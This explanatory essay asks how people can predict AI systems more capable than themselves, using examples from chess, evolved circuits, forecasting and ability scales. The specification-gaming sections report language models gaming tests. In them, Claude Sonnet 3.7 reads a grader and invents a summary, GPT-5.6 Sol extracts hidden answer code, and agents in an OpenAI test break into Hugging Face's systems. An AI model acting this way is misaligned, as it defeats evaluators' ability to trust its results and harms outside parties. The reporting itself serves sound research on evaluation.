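ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive puzzles that work like video games without instructions. The player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of the puzzles. At release, the best AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September.

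The score depends partly on how many moves a system needs compared with people, so Astra's 62.7% isn't the share of puzzles it solved, and the 0.50% in March may have made systems look less capable than they were. Even so, the gap between people and AI systems shrank greatly in about six months, while the puzzles stayed just as easy for people. Calling these games easy for people and hard for AI was correct in March, but would have been a poor guide to the systems released in September.

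The result also depends on the harness, the program a language model needs in order to play a game. The harness describes each new state of the game, passes on the model's moves and controls how much of the history the model can see. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the history.

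## What can you predict about a machine that outplays you?

Deep Blue's builders knew the rules by which it chose its moves, but they couldn't have said in advance which moves it would play against Kasparov. They could still expect it to beat almost anybody. When you can predict the result of a more capable agent's actions but not the actions themselves, you have Vingean uncertainty, named after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He once tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying nobody could write such a story.

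### The argument about Deep Blue

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses Deep Blue to explain the idea. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Anyone who could name each of Deep Blue's moves in advance could play chess as well as Deep Blue, simply by making those moves.
2. An ordinary player can't play as well as Deep Blue.
3. So an ordinary player can't name each of its moves in advance.
4. An ordinary player can still predict that Deep Blue will win.

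The conclusion about the moves follows from the two statements before it, but the prediction of a win needs separate evidence because nothing else on the list implies it.

Arbital adds that as a chess program gets stronger, people become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move. The part about the next move can't hold over the whole range of skill, because a program that picks legal moves at random loses to nearly everyone but is about as hard to predict as a program can be.

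### Predicting the moves

A commenter on the page asked why a person couldn't predict Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations on paper. In principle, a person could. But Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in three minutes, and a person working through one position a minute would need about 68,000 years to predict that one move.

A second copy of Deep Blue could predict its moves very well in only the three minutes. It might occasionally choose a different move, because small timing differences between hundreds of chips can affect the search. Whoever owned the copy could also play as well as Deep Blue, so anyone able to predict the moves could still match the play. The argument therefore applies to what people can work out for themselves in the time they have. Arbital allows for this by saying that programmers give up predicting the moves "without machine aid".

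The same reader doubted that Deep Blue was really better than people at chess, since a person could carry out every step it took, only more slowly. But in a timed game, that person would run out of time and lose. They also wouldn't need to know anything about chess to follow the instructions on paper, so succeeding that way would be little evidence of their own ability.

Many of Deep Blue's moves were easy to predict, though an ordinary player could not have predicted all of them. If a player in check has only one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can name it. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue's prepared openings could have recited its first several moves.

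A few moves can decide a chess game, so even a small error rate in predicting Deep Blue's moves matters. Suppose an observer has a 90% chance of predicting each move correctly. Over 40 moves, the observer would miss four on average, and the chance of getting them all right is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. The misses will often be moves that depend on lines Deep Blue calculated and the observer didn't. If so, a player who made the predicted moves would match Deep Blue most of the time and still lose to it.

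People can also fail to predict a move for reasons unrelated to skill. In noughts and crosses, the first player can start in any of the nine squares and still be sure of at least a draw, so even a perfect player can't know which square another perfect player will choose.

### Predicting the winner

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a brilliant chess player if one can't predict his moves. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two players apart, so he would guess the same move for both in any position. One answer is that he expects Kasparov to win most games against the grandmaster, even though he can't say which of Kasparov's moves will be the better ones.

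In a thought experiment, an observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move in every position, and a second machine picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Before any given move, the observer has the same expectations of both machines, but would bet on Deep Blue and against the random one. A move the observer thought unlikely is probably a good one they missed if Deep Blue made it, but probably a blunder if the random machine did.

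Standard probability theory has no good way to describe an observer who trusts a machine to play well but can't predict its moves. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), classical theories of rational decision assume logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from what they know. If such a reasoner knew that a machine would always act rationally, they could work out exactly what it would do. Real observers can't do this calculation, so they have to reason about the machine without knowing its moves. The paper calls this Vingean reflection and reports exact results only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any outcome above a fixed threshold.

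In chess, people don't need this theory to predict the winner, because they can use past results. The usual rating formula gives a player who is d points stronger than an opponent an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A club player might have a rating of 1500 and Deep Blue one of about 2800. For a rating gap of 1,300, the formula gives Deep Blue 99.94% of the points, so the club player should score about one point in 1,800 games. Ratings are less reliable across such large gaps, but Deep Blue would still be the clear favorite. You can make this forecast without knowing how Deep Blue plays.

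Predicting who will win a game is easy only when one player is much stronger. In its 1997 match with Kasparov, Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one, so someone who bet on it to win each game would have lost four of the six bets.

Even a large difference in strength can be a poor guide to who will win. KataGo, a Go program, is much stronger than the best human players by ordinary measures. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat it in 14 games out of 15, using a tactic that researchers had discovered by training another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. KataGo's earlier results were a good guide to how it would do against ordinary opponents, but not against someone who knew about this weakness.

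### Options the observer hasn't considered

The argument about Deep Blue applies only to games with more possibilities than a person can survey. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if an observer can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind. In noughts and crosses, an adult who knows the basic strategies can do this, so an opponent can't get more than a draw, however intelligent it is.

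A novice playing chess against a modern program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but can be sure it won't reach out and knock the board over. The program is therefore easy to contain in the wider world, even though it is uncontainable within the game.

Yudkowsky warns that every game and every computer is part of the real world. He imagines a noughts and crosses program that uses its own transistors as a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is absurd for any ordinary program, but it shows that a complete list of the moves in a game may not be a complete list of what the machine can do.

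In what he calls strong uncontainability, the observer wouldn't recognize the winning strategy even if they saw it. A person in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might well understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but they could study a drawing of an air conditioner and have no idea that it would work, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it. In chess, by contrast, a stronger player can usually explain a surprising move to a novice using rules the novice already knows.

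An agent can surprise its observers without being more capable than they are. Yudkowsky points out that a system may search among options that people find hard to think about, yet be less competent than a person overall. Failing to predict a machine's actions is therefore weak evidence that it is smarter than the observer.

### Yampolskiy's stronger claim

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) extends the argument from chess to every decision. He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do to achieve its aims, even if they know those aims. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts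 the definition.

The proof has the same limits as the argument about Deep Blue. It rules out predicting every decision, but a person who foresaw 99 decisions in 100 wouldn't contradict it. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance. A person can also know a decision they couldn't have made themselves. A driver whose navigation system displays the whole route knows every turn it will recommend, but may be unable to plan the route. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that the driver only learned the turns from the machine, so the proof, too, is about unaided prediction.

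He also cites two results from computer science. Rice's theorem says that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has a given property, such as producing a certain output. But people can often tell for a particular program. If its only instruction is to print the number 7, they know what it will print without running it.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that the detailed behaviour of some programs can be predicted only by running them, which he called computational irreducibility. But Yampolskiy himself describes a study by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld of grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Even where they couldn't shorten the calculation for each cell, they could sometimes find simpler rules that predicted the large-scale pattern. An observer may likewise be able to predict what a machine will achieve without knowing each step.

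Yampolskiy mainly adds a conclusion about safety, that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This doesn't follow from the proof alone. If a machine's only possible action is to display a legal chess move, people can know that it will do nothing else, even if they can't predict a single move. Yampolskiy would also need to show that nobody can restrict a superintelligence's actions in this way. That may be true, since a system that does useful work in the world needs many more options than a chess program, but his proof doesn't cover it.

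*Event horizon thesis*, a page on the website LessWrong, describes the even stronger view that people can foresee nothing about the world after superintelligence arrives, just as nobody can see into a black hole. But the page argues that people who can't predict everything a superintelligence does may still be able to predict some things.

### Thompson's circuit

In the chess examples, the observer knows the machine's goal. Experiments with evolutionary algorithms show how much prediction depends on that knowledge. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random candidates, scores each one, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this many times. It has no understanding of the task, but it can find solutions that its programmers would never have considered.

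*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment at the University of Sussex. Adrian Thompson used a chip with small cells that software can connect in different ways, and gave the algorithm a ten-by-ten corner of cells. The resulting circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by outputting five volts for one and zero for the other.

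An engineer would normally time the signal with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts within five nanoseconds, and one cycle of the lower tone lasts 200,000 times as long. Many people thought no arrangement of the cells could do the job.

The algorithm tested 50 circuits in each generation. It played each circuit five bursts of each tone and scored it higher the more its average output differed between the two tones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did the task perfectly as far as Thompson could see on his instruments. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks.

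Thompson held the cells' outputs at fixed values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Of the 100 cells, 32 mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when he fixed their values. He thought they probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. Engineers use such cells as on-off switches and design chips so that they can ignore everything else the electronics do, but the algorithm kept whatever raised the score.

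Thompson reports that the circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved and made brief errors outside it. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and after another 100 generations the algorithm had restored perfect performance. He expected that another chip might cause trouble, but he didn't try one for this paper. Other writers have made the story more dramatic. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), for example, says that the circuit worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory and depended on the peculiarities of one chip.

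A person who knew the scoring rule could have predicted that a successful circuit would tell the two tones apart, without knowing how it would do so. That person would have been in much the same position as someone watching Deep Blue, although no superior mind was at work. But a prediction that the circuit would also work outdoors in winter would probably have failed, because performance in the cold had not affected any circuit's score.

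### Meeting the score and missing the point

Lehman and colleagues collected stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. One comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on a board with no edges. One student evolved a neural network that could choose squares at almost any distance, and it began to win many games by placing a piece extremely far away. The other programs tried to expand their stored board to include the new piece, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss.

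Here the score measured what the student wanted, which was a program that won. An observer could have correctly predicted that the evolved network would win, but would have been wrong to expect it to win by playing well. It won by making a legal move that crashed the opponent's program, which is roughly what the chess novice could rule out.

In another case, the score itself didn't match what people wanted. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested GenProg, which uses evolution to repair faulty programs. They gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, and tested whether the numbers in each repaired version's output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Someone could have correctly predicted that the repaired program would pass the tests but wrongly expected it to sort the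 numbers.

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops planes landing on an aircraft carrier. A simulation gave better scores to controllers that put less force on the plane and the pilot. Almost at once, the algorithm produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found that these controllers, which would have been catastrophic on a real ship, were applying forces too large for the simulation to store. The recorded force returned to 0, just as a counter that can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255 does when it should show 256.

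Some of the surprises were successes. One team evolved gaits for a six-legged robot, looking for the fastest one for each combination of times its feet spent on the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet ever touching the ground, but in the simulation it turned onto its back and walked on its elbows.

The collection doesn't show how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so it leaves out all the experiments in which evolution did roughly what people expected. They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning about it. For example, the people who wrote the test missed the empty-list loophole, though it seems obvious now.

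### Specification gaming by language models

Specification gaming is meeting a task's stated criterion in a way its designer didn't intend. Language models do it too, and they are harder to predict than evolutionary algorithms. Feldt could be sure that evolution was favouring controllers with high scores, but a user who gives a language model a task can't be sure whether it will do what the user meant or whatever earns the best score.

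In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tests in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model had to complete a set of tasks described in separate files, but the file with an article to summarize was empty. The program that graded the answers checked only their format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the file was empty, read the grading program and made up a summary. In another test, the model, acting as a sales assistant, could reach its quarterly target only by recording invalid sales.

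Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the eight tests. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models did so least. The researchers also compared four pairs of models in which one had received further training that rewarded reasoning when it led to correct answers. This training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170% in relative terms, so a model that had gamed the specification 20% of the time would do so 26% to 54% of the time.

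The cause of the increase isn't certain. Some models without the extra training couldn't get far enough in the harder tests to game them, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability. But the increase averaged 301% in coding tasks, compared with 43% in the others. Much of the training used coding problems, so the models may have learned to game tests from those problems.

Some of the tests are also open to other interpretations. In one, the researchers told the model that a particular wrong answer would receive the most points, and counted it as gaming if the model chose that answer. The model may have been following what looked like an instruction. In another, the researchers counted it as gaming if a customer-service model sent a link for rating its performance less often to angry customers than to friendly ones. A tactful person might do the same without thinking about the ratings.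 The researchers chose situations in which gaming was easy, so users can't infer from the reported rates how often to expect it in ordinary work.

Telling models not to exploit particular features of the task, or allowing them to give up, greatly reduced gaming but didn't end it. Whether they pursued the score or did what people meant varied with the model, the task and the wording of the instructions, so an observer can't predict these models by assuming that they always do one or the other.

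### One model, three time horizons

Gaming can also make it hard to tell what a model can do. In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in human working time, but detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defined cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a strategy the task didn't allow. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

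METR's estimate depended on what it did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR can measure reliably |

The same results can produce all three figures. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solves it honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the researchers exclude the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Nobody knows how many of the four it could have solved honestly. When METR excluded cheating attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

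According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, a figure of 11.3 hours would put the model about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model's abilities in software and research weren't significantly beyond those of the best existing systems. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

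If you had predicted only that GPT-5.6 Sol would do whatever produced a passing result, you would have been right about many attempts that METR marked as failures. To use the model for real work, you also need to know how often it will do the work itself rather than just produce a passing result, and METR couldn't determine that for long tasks.

### Aims and available actions

People can be confident about what a capable machine will achieve only as far as they know its aim and the actions it can take. They knew both for Deep Blue. Its programmers had built it to look for moves that led to winning positions, and it could only show a move on a screen, while an IBM employee sat opposite Kasparov and moved the pieces.

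People who run AI agents on computer networks often know much less. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. An observer might have guessed that the agents would try to get a good score, but would hardly have considered another company's computers part of the test.

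In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligent machines. He reasoned that people will build the machines and can therefore influence what the machines value. Anyone who could work out the builders' values would then have a good idea of what the machines would bring about. His argument holds only if the machines pursue what their builders value. The people who tested GenProg wanted a program that sorted numbers, but nobody could have predicted the empty list from that wish alone. Builders may get better at giving machines the aims they intend, which would strengthen Bostrom's argument.

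The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested ruling out what the laws of physics forbid, which doesn't require knowing what a machine is trying to do. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital. However intelligent a machine is, it shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because chemical reactions don't change one element into another. But the prediction wouldn't hold for a machine that could use a particle accelerator, which physicists at CERN have used to turn tiny amounts of lead into gold.

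## What works better than imagining yourself in the machine's place?

People who know a machine's goal and the actions it can take can often predict what it will achieve without imagining themselves doing the task. Other ways to avoid mental simulation are to work out what any solution would have to do, fit a statistical model to the machine's past results, study its answers, or practise predicting what it will do.

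### Starting with unlimited computing power

In unbounded analysis, a person first asks what program would solve a problem if computing power were unlimited, and only then what program they could actually run. For the million files, a program with unlimited computing power could compare every pair. That gives the right list, so the remaining problem is to get the same list with less computation, which the table of codes does. For chess, the unlimited program could follow every line of play to the end of the game.

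Defenders of this approach, many of whom work on the safety of future AI systems, value it mainly because it exposes confusion. Someone who can't describe a program that would solve a problem even on an impossibly large computer doesn't yet know what work the problem involves. Poe couldn't see how a machine made of wheels could choose a chess move, so he had no way to judge how hard it would be. Shannon could describe a program that would play perfectly, and the remaining obstacle was the amount of computation it needed. Alpha-beta pruning reduces that computation by skipping branches of the tree of possible moves, so nobody could have thought of it before they had the idea of searching that tree.

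People can hide what they don't know behind a name or a symbol. Suppose a designer says that a chess program should calculate the "ideal goodness" of each move and play the best one. The designer can easily write the parts that draw the board, read the opponent's move and pick the highest number, but doesn't know what to write for the part that calculates ideal goodness. "Follow every line of play to the end and see who wins" would fill that gap, even though no computer could finish the calculation. Someone who predicts that a machine will "understand" a photograph similarly needs to specify the steps it would follow.

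Knowing how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power doesn't let anyone predict how long it will take to find a method that real computers can run. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years after Shannon's article on computer chess, and nobody has published a practical way to break a good modern cipher.

Assuming unlimited computing power can also remove the difficulty that people wanted to study. Suppose researchers want to know how a program could judge whether to replace itself with an improved version. With unlimited power, it could run the new version in full and see everything it would do. But then the old program must be larger than the new one, while the researchers wanted to study replacements more capable than the original. Mistakes in an unbounded program are also harder to catch, because nobody can run it.

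Unbounded analysis is less useful for systems that people train rather than design. Deep Blue's engineers wrote its search, so an observer who understood ideal search already knew a good deal about it. For a trained network, an observer can ask what would get the best score in training, but very different methods may get that score. The network that learned clock arithmetic first got its training sums right by memorizing them, and later by adding angles, so its correct answers on those sums didn't show which method it was using.

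Defenders could reasonably reply that they want to understand the problem, not predict a particular network. But that doesn't help someone who has to decide today whether to trust a chatbot's answer.

### Predicting from past results

A statistical predictor can work without a theory of how the machine answers questions. It needs a record of which questions the machine got right and wrong, and some description of each question. The simplest predictor uses only the machine's average score. If a model scores 80% on a test, it has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question picked at random from that test, but the average doesn't identify which questions it will get wrong.

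Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, described each question by the abilities it demands. They wrote 18 scales, running from 0 to 5 and above, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and understanding other minds. In a well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

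Some scales measure difficulty that has little to do with ability. A question with ten easy sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, though it requires no more mathematical skill. Another number measures how hard the answer is to guess, since guessing is easier on a multiple-choice question than on an open one. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones.

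They then gave the questions to 15 language models and defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. Comparing totals would lead to the opposite prediction, since the abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5.

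For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, using the ratings and the model's record. They compared these predictors with two that used the wording of the question. Each score is based on pairs of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, and is the proportion of pairs in which the predictor gave the first a better chance. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models.

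| What the predictor used | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the abilities demanded | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The question's text, read by a retrained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numbers standing for the question's words, averaged | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

A benchmark here is a collection of test questions, often covering several tasks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predictor that averaged words did slightly worse than guessing. It scored 0.40 for GPT-4o, which means it usually put the pairs in the wrong order. It had presumably learned to associate certain words with right answers, but in the new collection those words went with wrong answers.

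The ability ratings held up better, though they also lost accuracy, most of all for models that write out their reasoning before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the small range of tasks and the lack of questions too hard for the best models. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the same questions would be even less useful for finding where they fail. The scales also leave out robotics and tasks involving pictures or sound.

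Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, got much weaker results. They paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple predictors, for a total of 492 pairs, and trained the predictors on the text of questions from one large multiple-choice test. Most pairs did little better or worse than guessing on other questions from the same test, and the best scored about 0.7. Results were generally worse on a different collection of questions.

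The two studies' results probably differ so much partly because of the questions they used. A predictor that covers 63 tasks can improve its score by separating harder tasks from easier ones, but a predictor for a single test has to separate questions that look much alike, which is often what a user needs.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured how many questions a user could safely hand over to a model. Suppose a model gets 75 out of 100 questions right, and its user accepts at most 10% wrong answers. With a perfect predictor of the model's errors, the user could hand over 83 questions, of which the model would get eight wrong. If the predictor were useless, any selection would contain about 25% wrong answers, so the user couldn't rely on the model at all. The best real pairs of model and predictor did well when users accepted 20% errors, but the share of questions users could hand over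 fell sharply at a 10% limit and was almost zero below 5%.

People may do no better than these predictors. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online challenge by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than random guessing. Neither team tested people and its predictors on the same questions, so their results can't show which are more accurate.

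### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can try to learn the ideas a machine uses instead of predicting its behavior from the outside. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that were new to people, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

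The researchers compared the network's internal activity along the line of play AlphaZero chose with its activity along inferior lines, and looked for patterns that were consistently stronger in the chosen line. Each pattern might represent an idea behind the plan.

To find patterns that a student could learn, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed a particular pattern. If the pattern was teachable, this version should then choose better moves in other positions that showed it. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the rest because games between human grandmasters could account for those patterns about as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

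In one of the remaining positions, most players would capture with a rook and press their attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told the grandmasters what the ideas were, and the researchers had no names for them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the score measured how well the grandmasters could predict the program.

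| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 ideas, the same on three and worse on two. One called a plan useful but "not natural".

Four people and about 100 attempts are not much evidence. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and mention that some puzzles may have been easier than others. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong, which would have helped them without their understanding AlphaZero's ideas. A comparison group that spent the same time on other surprising puzzles would have helped to distinguish this effect from real understanding. Even after the lessons, some of the best players in the world missed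 more than half of the moves.

Some of a network's ideas may be much harder to teach. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for human ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a chess network that plays at grandmaster level (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025). They detected these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strong play. The deeper layers may use other ideas, or the same ideas in a form the researchers' tools couldn't detect.

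When people do learn something from a machine, they can pass it on. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), people learned a task in chains, each generation from the one before. Chains that began with a machine still did better in the fourth generation than all-human chains. But the experiment measured how well people did the task themselves, not whether they could predict what the machine would do.

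### Practice

The parents, puzzle-solvers and programmers in earlier experiments often kept misjudging AI systems after using them. People seem to learn more when they can see what went wrong. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 people who used a program that translates spoken French into written English.

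Each participant worked through 16 short passages. They could hear the French and read the program's translation, and for each sentence they chose whether to accept that translation or request a professional one. A second program then used the resulting text to answer a question about the passage, so participants couldn't make up for a bad translation with their own knowledge.

A right answer earned up to 12 points, and a wrong one lost six. In a passage of four sentences, a participant who replaced one sentence could earn at most nine points, and one who replaced all four couldn't earn any. To score well, people had to find the one sentence with a mistake that would make the answer wrong. Eleven of the 16 passages contained such a mistake.

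Participants who knew French well or fairly well improved as they went along. Those with only basic French didn't improve; they tended to replace more sentences to be safe, and fell further behind the best possible score. Everyone could see whether the final answer was right, but when it was wrong, probably only people with enough French could work out which mistake was responsible.

Participants most easily noticed sentences that were incomplete or sounded odd. They had the most trouble learning that the translation program did worse on some subjects than others, such as sport compared with science. Noticing mainly incomplete or odd sentences is a weakness, because a fluent translation can also be wrong.

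Some participants also saw the program's transcript of the French, which helped them learn where it failed because they could see when it had transcribed a word wrongly. Others saw likely errors highlighted in the translation. They scored better with the highlighting, but they came to depend on it and learned less about the program. Each condition had only 15 people, with between four and seven at each level of French, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

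### Explanations and lists of known mistakes

It is easy to overestimate how well someone can predict a model. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who knows the subject can work out the right answer, guess that the model will give it, and be correct about 90% of the time without having learned anything about the model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) therefore describes tests that use a balanced mix of the model's right and wrong answers. Participants must make a prediction for every example, and they never see explanations of the examples they are tested on. The researchers also measure how well people predict without explanations, to tell whether the explanations help.

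Explanations have often failed to help people predict a model's answers. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could change the wording of an example and watch how the model's prediction and its explanation changed. They were only slightly better than chance at predicting its answers to new examples, and no better than people who had seen no explanations. Explanations didn't help even when the model just gave every word a weight and added up the weights, so the complexity of the model can't be the whole reason they failed.

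A language model's fluent explanations of its answers may raise people's confidence in predicting its behavior more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With so few people, the gain in accuracy may be due to chance. An explanation can also be false, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one during addition.

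A list of what a model gets wrong may be more useful. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023, teaching people where GPT-3.5 tended to fail, but it didn't make them more accurate when they answered exam questions with the model's help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined why the teaching hadn't helped.

The researchers point out that someone may know a model will get a question wrong and still be unable to answer it themselves. A test of final answers won't show that this person has learned to predict the model. The lessons did help when the researchers asked people directly whether the model would succeed.

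The lessons can cover only mistakes that follow a pattern. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for skills on which a model failed at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5, accounting for 37.6% of its errors, but only one for the more capable GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2%. Someone who had learned that one pattern perfectly would have had no warning of nearly 90% of GPT-4o's mistakes. Automatic methods for finding the patterns gave mixed results, so people may have to list them by hand for each new model.

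### The record of expert forecasts

Experts who forecast AI progress usually predict what systems will be able to do by a certain date, not how they will do it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

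Earlier forecasts of test scores erred in the same direction. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict results on four tests a year ahead. They expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. Only one of the four scores was below their forecast, on a test of how well image-recognition programs resist deliberately altered pictures.

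In a tournament the institute held in 2022, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. One result doesn't prove that 8.6% was an unreasonable forecast, since events with that probability should happen about one time in twelve, but it fits the general pattern.

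Other experts have expected far too much of computers. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years. Programs have since matched radiologists at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals still need radiologists because they do much more than read scans.

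Most of the forecasts here that were too low are about test scores, while most of those that were too high are about whole jobs or very general abilities. This may be because the slowest part of a job can hold up the rest, as Amdahl's formula shows for speed. But these are well-known examples, and people remember striking failures better than roughly correct forecasts. Simon and Newell's chess forecast also doesn't fit the pattern.

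A forecaster can be right about what machines will achieve but wrong about how they will do it, or the reverse. Hofstadter allowed that programs might one day beat everyone at chess, but was wrong about what that would take.

### An illustration: halving the time that tests take

Suppose a company has a program with 2,000 automatic tests, each checking that some part of it still works. The tests run one after another and take 20 minutes. The owner tells an AI agent to halve that time. This invented case shows how someone might predict what the agent will do without imagining a programmer at a desk.

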